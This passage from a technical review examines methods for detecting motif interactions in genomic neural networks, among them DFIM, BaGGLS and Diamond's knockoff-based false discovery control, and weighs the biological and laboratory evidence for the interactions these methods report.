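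Their design avoids two weaknesses of the ELF1 and SIX5 simulation. In some datasets, two variants affect the disease only in combination, and neither has any average effect alone. Adding their separate effects would lower the usual training loss no more than ignoring both variants, so a network has to learn the interaction to do better. Another 288 datasets include variants that have effects of their own, which can reveal whether a method reports variants as interacting only because they are important.

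To save time, van Hilten and colleagues altered only the 100 variants with the highest DeepLIFT importance, and kept the highest-scoring partner for each. This is sensible with thousands of variants, but it can miss interactions. In the earlier XOR example, both features had zero attribution when both were on, even though the output depended entirely on their interaction.

The statistical model BaGGLS also looks for interactions in attributions, but it compares many sequences without altering any of them. Lemanczyk, Kock and colleagues (2026) tested it on the motif of the factor REST, which has two halves in a fixed order and spacing. They trained five small networks on 35,000 synthetic sequences and computed attributions with Integrated Gradients. They then scanned the sequences for 755 known human motifs and averaged the attributions within each match.

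The model predicts a sequence's label from these motif attributions and their pairwise products. It shrinks the coefficients of most of the 1,500 terms towards zero, on the assumption that those terms have no effect. The product of the two REST halves' attributions ranked among the top 20 terms in 82.7% of the tests, with a median rank of 4. The separate attributions had median ranks of 15 and 14.

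This is a good result given how many spurious motif matches the scan produces, but there was only one interaction to find. A large coefficient means that the product helps to predict the label across sequences, but it doesn't show that one half changes the other's effect in a particular sequence. Lemanczyk and colleagues also point out that no analysis of this kind can recover an interaction that the network failed to learn.

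### Controlling false discoveries

None of these tests shows how many of the pairs DFIM reports are likely to be false. Diamond, introduced earlier as a way to separate interaction from importance, is designed to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false pairs among those a method reports.

Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on ten formulas from the Neural Interaction Detection paper. Each dataset has 20,000 samples and 30 features, of which only the first ten affect the outcome. In one formula, $x_8$, $x_9$ and $x_{10}$ are multiplied together, while $x_4$ and $x_5$ interact in a separate term. The pair $x_4$ and $x_8$ therefore provides a kind of control that the ELF1 and SIX5 simulation lacked, because both features affect the outcome but their effects add.

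Diamond's dummy features are called knockoffs. They have the same correlations with each other and with the other features as the originals do, but they contain no extra information about the outcome. Chen and colleagues train a model on all 60 features, and any interaction that appears to involve a knockoff must be false.

The next step is to use these false pairs to estimate how many pairs of original features are false. Let $K$ be the number of pairs above some threshold that include at least one knockoff, and $KK$ the number in which both features are knockoffs. The estimate is

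$$\text{false pairs} \approx K - 2KK.$$

When two irrelevant features score highly by chance, each is equally likely to be an original or a knockoff. For every pair of two knockoffs, we therefore expect one pair of two originals and two mixed pairs. The knockoff pairs and mixed pairs together account for $3KK$ of the $K$ pairs, and we expect another $KK$ false pairs made up of two originals. The remaining $K-3KK$ pairs combine a relevant feature with a knockoff, and we expect as many that combine a relevant feature with an irrelevant original. Adding $KK$ to $K-3KK$ gives the formula.

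Suppose 50 pairs of originals are above the threshold, along with 14 pairs that include a knockoff. Three of those 14 consist of two knockoffs. The estimate is 14 − 2 × 3 = 8 false pairs, or 16% of the 50. Chen and colleagues set a target of 20%, so they would accept this threshold.

When they applied this procedure to ordinary interaction scores, the actual false discovery rate exceeded the target because of the bias towards important features described earlier. Knockoffs are unimportant, so they don't show how high a false pair of important features can score. For example, if such pairs typically score 0.5 and pairs with knockoffs score 0.05, a threshold of 0.3 would accept many false pairs, but the number estimated from the knockoffs would be close to zero.

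Diamond corrects for this by modelling the reported score $e_{ij}$ of features $i$ and $j$ as

$$e_{ij} = s_{ij} + g_i(e_i) + g_j(e_j) + b_{ij} + \text{noise},$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the importance of each feature by itself, $g_i$ and $g_j$ are fitted curves, and $b_{ij}$ allows for features that score highly whatever the outcome. The part left over, $s_{ij}$, is the corrected interaction score. With this correction, Diamond kept the false discovery rate below the target for every type of model they tried, including one poorly suited to the data. It was usually too cautious, which means that it also missed some real interactions. Three alternative procedures, two of which used p-values from permutations, failed to control the rate.

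For neural networks, Chen and colleagues tested two scores based on second derivatives and one based on the network's weights, but not DFIM. Scores based on second derivatives are exactly zero for a function whose effects add, so the false interactions presumably arose because the trained networks only approximated the true formulas. DFIM would probably have the same problem with such networks.

Using the whole procedure on DNA would be difficult because it treats each feature as a column that means the same thing in every sample, whereas a motif can appear anywhere in a sequence or not at all. A simpler option is to apply only the correction to DFIM scores. This wouldn't guarantee a false discovery rate of 20%, but it would stop strong motifs from ranking highly just because they are strong.

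## What the maps say about biology

A high interaction score can support the claim that the network uses the interaction, which we can check by running the network on altered sequences, as in the simulations with implanted motifs. It can also support the claim that the interaction happens in cells, but to check that we need evidence that doesn't come from the network.

That evidence also has to test an interaction, not just an effect. If a laboratory breaks motif A and less protein binds nearby, that shows A matters. To show that A interacts with motif B, the laboratory would also have to break A in DNA where B is already broken, and find that binding falls by a different amount. Greenside and colleagues applied DFIM to three real datasets in 2018, and most of the outside evidence for their findings concerns the effects of individual features.

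### GATA1 and TAL1

Red blood cells need both GATA1 and TAL1 to develop. Greenside and colleagues trained a network on 1,000-base sequences from K562, a human cell line that resembles early red blood cells. The positive sequences were centred on sites where ChIP-seq had found GATA1, TAL1 or the related factor GATA2, and the negative ones were other accessible sites. The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.953 on held-out sequences.

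They then located every match to the GATA1 and TAL1 motifs in the positive sequences and scored each pair with GATA1 as the source. They grouped the pairs by distance, with 13,004 pairs within 20 bases, 18,898 at 20 to 50, 28,684 at 50 to 100, and 211,154 at 100 to 200. The closest pairs had higher scores than each of the other groups, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁶. A few pairs about 70 bases apart also had strong scores.

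With so many pairs, even a small difference would give a tiny p-value. Part of the trend also has a simpler explanation. The sequences are centred on binding sites, so working motifs tend to lie near the middle and therefore near each other, while chance matches can be anywhere. A distant pair is therefore more likely to include a chance match, which has little attribution to lose. A fairer test would compare close and distant pairs whose motifs had similar attributions before the perturbation.

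The GATA1 and TAL1 proteins work together. *Genome-Wide Organization of GATA1 and TAL1 Determined at High Resolution* describes a protein complex that forms around TAL1 and includes GATA1 bound to its own DNA site. This is a plausible mechanism for an interaction between their motifs, but it doesn't show how the motifs' effects combine.

For the longer distances, Greenside and colleagues cite a mouse study, *Exploiting genetic variation to uncover rules of transcription factor binding* (Behera, Evans and colleagues, 2018), which compared three kinds of red-blood-cell precursor from different inbred strains. Any two differ at 3.9 to 5.5 million single DNA letters, so many motifs are intact in one strain and broken in another. Broken GATA1 motifs reduced TAL1 binding up to 75 bases away.

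GATA1 might bring TAL1 to the DNA by binding to the TAL1 protein, whether or not a TAL1 motif is nearby. The effects of the GATA1 and TAL1 motifs on TAL1 binding could then be additive.

Another of their results comes closer to testing an interaction. Variants that broke a GATA1 motif did less damage when more helper motifs, which promote GATA1 binding, lay within 100 bases. But Behera and colleagues measured damage as a percentage. If the GATA1 motif contributes 10 units of binding and the helpers contribute another 10, breaking the motif removes 100% of the binding without the helpers and 50% with them, although the loss is 10 units both times. The result therefore shows an interaction on a logarithmic scale, but possibly none on the original scale.

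They also predicted GATA1 binding with a logistic regression. Adding the match scores of seven nearby motifs raised the share of true binding sites it found from 34% to 57%, at the same false discovery rate. This shows that nearby motifs help predict binding, but it doesn't show that they interact, because a logistic regression on separate motif scores adds their effects in the log-odds and can improve this much without any interaction terms.

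The best evidence that the GATA1 and TAL1 motifs interact comes from older experiments that the DFIM paper cites, in which the activity of a piece of DNA depended on having the two motifs 8 to 10 bases apart. Changing the distance leaves both motifs intact, so it should make little difference if they act independently. The experiments support the DFIM result for close pairs, but not the one for pairs 70 bases apart.

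### Variants that change protein binding

A binding quantitative trait locus (bQTL) is a position where people's DNA differs by one letter and a protein binds one version more strongly than the other. Greenside and colleagues used bQTLs that earlier experiments had found in cultured human white blood cells for five transcription factors (JUND, NFKB, SPI1, STAT1 and POU2F1). Their network predicted accessibility in 18 cell types and was not trained on the bQTL measurements, so the bQTLs were an independent test of what it had learned.

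For each bQTL, they switched the letter and recorded the largest absolute interaction score among bases within 15 positions. They did the same for an equal number of control variants, which lay in similar regions but had almost no measured effect on binding. The bQTLs had significantly higher scores for all five factors.

One JUND variant changes an A to a G inside a strong JUND motif. Human cells with the A bind more JUND, and in the network the G removes the attribution of the entire motif. An SPI1 variant lies just outside a weak site where only the four letters GGAA match the usual motif. Changing the variant's T to a C, the version with weaker binding, removes the attribution of those four letters.

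These are good predictions, but ordinary ISM might have made them too. Because DeepLIFT's scores for one mutation sum to its total effect, a variant with a large effect will usually have some large interaction scores. The controls were variants with little or no effect, so the comparison can't separate interactions from effects. Scoring the same variants with ISM would show whether the interaction scores add anything.

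DFIM adds a guess about which motif a variant disrupts. Greenside and colleagues cite studies in which 70% to 90% of variants of this kind lie outside strong matches to known motifs, and they suggest that many of these variants alter the letters around weak sites, as in the SPI1 example. A laboratory could test this hypothesis by measuring the T and C versions with the GGAA intact and with it broken.

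There is less evidence for interactions over longer distances. One SPI1 variant had a strong interaction with a RUNX1 motif, which is 20 bases away according to the article's text and 40 according to a caption. The experiments measured how the variant changes SPI1 binding, but not whether that change depends on the RUNX1 motif.

### The letters around a yeast binding site

The third study concerns the yeast transcription factor Cbf1 and the ten variable bases around its core site, CACGTG. It uses data from *Comprehensive, high-resolution binding energy landscapes reveal context dependencies of transcription factor binding*, in which Le, Shimko and colleagues measured binding energies for all $4^{10}$ (just over a million) combinations of those bases. Independent effects on binding energy should add, so an interaction here is harder to dismiss as a product of the output scale.

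Greenside and colleagues averaged the absolute interaction scores over the 5,000 sequences that bound Cbf1 most strongly. One of the strongest interactions was between a T immediately before the core, T(−1), and an A immediately after it, A(+1). They also found a strong interaction between T(−1) and T(+2) that the earlier analysis had not identified. In the 5,000 weakest binders, all the interactions were weak.

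Le and colleagues had already found the T(−1)–A(+1) interaction by fitting a linear surrogate model to the predictions of the same network. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the network uses this interaction, but it isn't independent evidence about the protein.

Le and colleagues found that the network's predicted energies agreed with separate biochemical measurements. Alexandari (2020) trained networks on data from two other binding assays and predicted how strongly Cbf1 and a related factor, Pho4, would bind millions of synthetic sequences. Those predictions agreed closely with the measured energies. This agreement confirms that the surrounding letters have the effects the first network predicts, though a network could match the energies fairly well and still get one particular pair wrong.

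Unusually, we could test this pair without a network. The library contains every combination of bases, so we can compute the second difference between positions −1 and +1 directly from the measured energies, for any choice of replacement bases. Averaging over the $4^8$ (65,536) backgrounds formed by the other eight positions would remove much of the measurement noise.

The new interaction between T(−1) and T(+2) also allows a check of the map. CACGTG reads the same on both strands of DNA, so a sequence with T(−1) and T(+2) has A(−2) and A(+1) when read from the other strand. If the DNA beyond the ten variable bases has little influence, the map should show an equally strong interaction between A(−2) and A(+1). The T(−1)–A(+1) pair is its own reverse complement, so this check doesn't apply to it.

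### More interactions or better ones?

Jabeen and Ben-Hur compared DFIM with SATORI, the method that reads interactions from attention weights, on three sets of real sequences:

| Data | Sequences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible human promoters | 20,613 | SATORI reported many more interactions |
| Accessible DNA in Arabidopsis | 80,000 | SATORI reported many more interactions |
| Arabidopsis enhancers | 4,327 enhancers and 43,270 other sequences | DFIM reported about as many as a deeper SATORI network with the entropy penalty |

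Nobody knows how many interactions there are to find, so these results don't show that SATORI is the better method, even though it came out ahead in two comparisons and tied in the third. The two methods also use different scores and thresholds, and a method can report more interactions by lowering its threshold.

The counts also changed a lot with choices that have little to do with biology. On the human promoters, the entropy penalty increased the number of interactions but lowered the basic network's area under the ROC curve for predicting accessibility from 0.82 to 0.79. Loading known motifs into the first layer increased the number much further on the promoters, but did relatively poorly on the Arabidopsis enhancers.

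Jabeen and Ben-Hur checked the pairs they found against HIPPIE, a database of known interactions between human proteins. Every method found SP7 and KDM2B, a pair that is in the database, and the networks with preloaded motifs had the most matches. But a longer list will have more matches by chance. If 2% of all possible pairs were in the database, 1,000 random pairs would give about 20 matches and 100 random pairs about two. We should compare each method's matches with the number expected from a random list of the same length.

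A protein interaction is also different from an interaction between motifs. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (Liu, Jessa and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for factors to cooperate. They can touch each other, which tends to require a fixed spacing between their motifs, or compete with the same nucleosome, one of the protein spools that DNA wraps around. Competing with a nucleosome allows flexible spacing and doesn't require the factors to touch, so a protein database could miss such pairs.

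We may also have the wrong protein. Many factors belong to families with almost identical motifs, so a motif match often can't identify the factor that binds there. Behera and colleagues found that variants in the TCF12 motif affected GATA1 binding but barely changed the binding of TCF12 itself. They suspect that the factor involved is E2A, which has a very similar motif. If so, looking up TCF12 and GATA1 in a protein database would tell us about the wrong pair.

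### Why equally accurate networks can disagree

*Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies how much interactions can differ between equally accurate models. A Rashomon set contains every model of a certain type whose error exceeds a reference model's by at most a small amount $\epsilon$.

Their simplest example is the task of finding a root of $ax^2+bx+c=0$. Two formulas do this without error:

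$$\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2-4ac}}{2a} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-b-\sqrt{b^2-4ac}}{2a}.$$

When $a=1$, raising $b$ from 3 to 4 and $c$ from 0 to 2 gives a second difference between $b$ and $c$ of about +0.41 for the first formula and −0.41 for the second. Both models are perfect, but their interactions have opposite signs. This is partly a trick, because the task accepts either root and the formulas give different ones.

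Their next example doesn't have this problem. They generated data from a formula with known interactions and trained a network that predicted the outcome accurately. They then ranked pairs of features by the strength of their interaction in the network. The ranking separated true from false interactions with an area under the ROC curve of only 0.56, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues then explored the Rashomon set by multiplying a network's inputs by different factors and keeping every version whose error stayed within the tolerance. They measured an interaction by scrambling two features together and comparing the increase in error with the sum of the increases from scrambling each alone. (They also call this a feature interaction score, but it differs from DFIM's.) For models predicting reoffending among 7,214 Florida defendants, the interaction between age and race ranged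 from −0.0009 to +0.0021 across the set.

Networks retrained from different random starting weights covered a range about 200 times narrower. These results suggest that the common precaution of training a few copies with different random seeds can greatly understate how much the interactions could vary. The wider range is closer to a worst case, though, because people don't normally rescale a network's inputs after training it.

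The problem is worse in genomic data when motifs usually occur together. Suppose that of 1,000 training sequences, 480 have both motifs, 480 have neither, 20 have only the first, and 20 have only the second. The second difference depends on all four groups, but a network could be wrong about every sequence with a single motif and still be 96% accurate. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* similarly notes that natural DNA doesn't contain enough pairs of motifs for robust statistical conclusions about cooperation and spacing. The Cbf1 library avoids this imbalance because it includes every combination equally.

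Good accuracy on held-out DNA gives limited reassurance. Nagai and colleagues point out that related sequences can lie on different chromosomes, so holding out whole chromosomes doesn't guarantee that the test sequences are new. They argue that networks generalise poorly to altered sequences partly because networks trained on natural genomes tend to learn broad statistical associations instead of causal rules. Networks trained on many cell types are also biased towards features those cell types share, and can underrepresent the features that distinguish closely related cells.

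It therefore makes sense to compare maps from networks with different architectures and training data. Agreement between them is encouraging, but networks trained on the same genome could all have learned the same misleading association.

### What laboratories have tested

The most direct test of an interaction is to measure the second difference in the laboratory, which takes more work than testing an effect. An effect is the difference between two measurements, while an interaction combines four, so its variance is twice as large if the errors are independent. Detecting an interaction would take twice as many replicates of each version as detecting an effect of the same size, and eight times as many if the interaction were half as large as the effect.

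Perhaps for this reason, much of the laboratory work that accompanies these networks tests something easier. Liu and colleagues trained networks for 189 cell types from human fetuses and found 508 motifs, more than half of them composites of two sites. Some composites required precise spacing, while others were flexible. In the laboratory, they confirmed that six enhancers known to be active in the heart are also active in the liver. This supports their map of enhancers but doesn't test the predicted spacing rules.

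Work on fruit flies provides more direct support. Seitz and colleagues report that experiments have confirmed several mechanisms found with DeepSTARR, a network that predicts enhancer activity in fly cells. Earlier analyses of that network had found that the DNA letters around a motif have an effect, and that motifs cooperate in a way that depends on the distance between them.

*Transfer learning reveals sequence determinants of the quantitative response* (2025) tests a different kind of interaction, between a DNA sequence and the amount of a protein. The networks predicted which sequences make a regulatory element more or less sensitive to a loss of the proteins TWIST1 or SOX9. The researchers attached 19 elements to a gene whose activity is easy to measure and varied the amount of each protein in the cells. They report that measurements on mutated elements supported the predictions. Measuring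 intact and mutated DNA at high and low protein doses gives the four conditions needed for a second difference, although only one of the two features is in the DNA.

Sometimes we can infer an interaction without making the double mutant. Behera and colleagues used CRISPR to make small deletions at a GATA1 site near the mouse gene *Bola1*. Very little GATA1 binding remained after they deleted the motif, or after they deleted letters right beside it and kept the motif intact. Suppose each deletion lowers binding from 100 to 10. The second difference is then 100 − 10 − 10 plus whatever binding remains after both deletions. Binding can't be negative, so the interaction is at least 80. The neighbouring letters could be part of GATA1's own binding site, so this may not be an interaction between two motifs. On a logarithmic scale, we would still need the double mutant to infer an interaction.

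Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing cooperation between motifs that a network had predicted, in *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*. They trained one network on accessibility in mouse embryonic stem cells and another on the binding of five factors. They compared each motif's predicted effect on accessibility in random DNA with the effect of breaking it in its natural place in the genome. Strong copies of a motif for Oct4 and Sox2 had about 35% more effect in the genome than in random DNA, while for weak copies the increase was about threefold.

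In the network, most of this extra effect came from cooperation with other motifs. A weaker motif's effect correlated much more strongly with its distance to the strongest motif in the region (0.37 to 0.38) than with the quality of its own match (0.06 to 0.11).

Weilert and colleagues tested these predictions by editing the DNA of living cells. In an enhancer of the gene *Btbd11*, they changed two letters of a weak Oct4-Sox2 motif that lies beside a strong Sox2 motif. Accessibility fell significantly, though by a slightly different amount than predicted. This confirms that a poor match to a motif can affect accessibility, but they didn't need to measure an interaction to see that.

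Their experiment near the gene *Akr1cl* is more informative. The enhancer there has two Sox2 motifs, one closer to its neighbours than the other. They broke each motif in separate cells, then measured accessibility and Sox2 binding. They conclude that identical motif sequences have different effects depending on which motifs are nearby, as the network had predicted.

This tests whether context changes a motif's effect, which is much closer to an interaction than most of the 2018 evidence. But the two positions also differ in their surrounding letters and their location within the enhancer. Repeating both edits after breaking the strong neighbouring motif would separate these explanations. If the neighbour causes the difference, the nearer Sox2 motif should lose its advantage.
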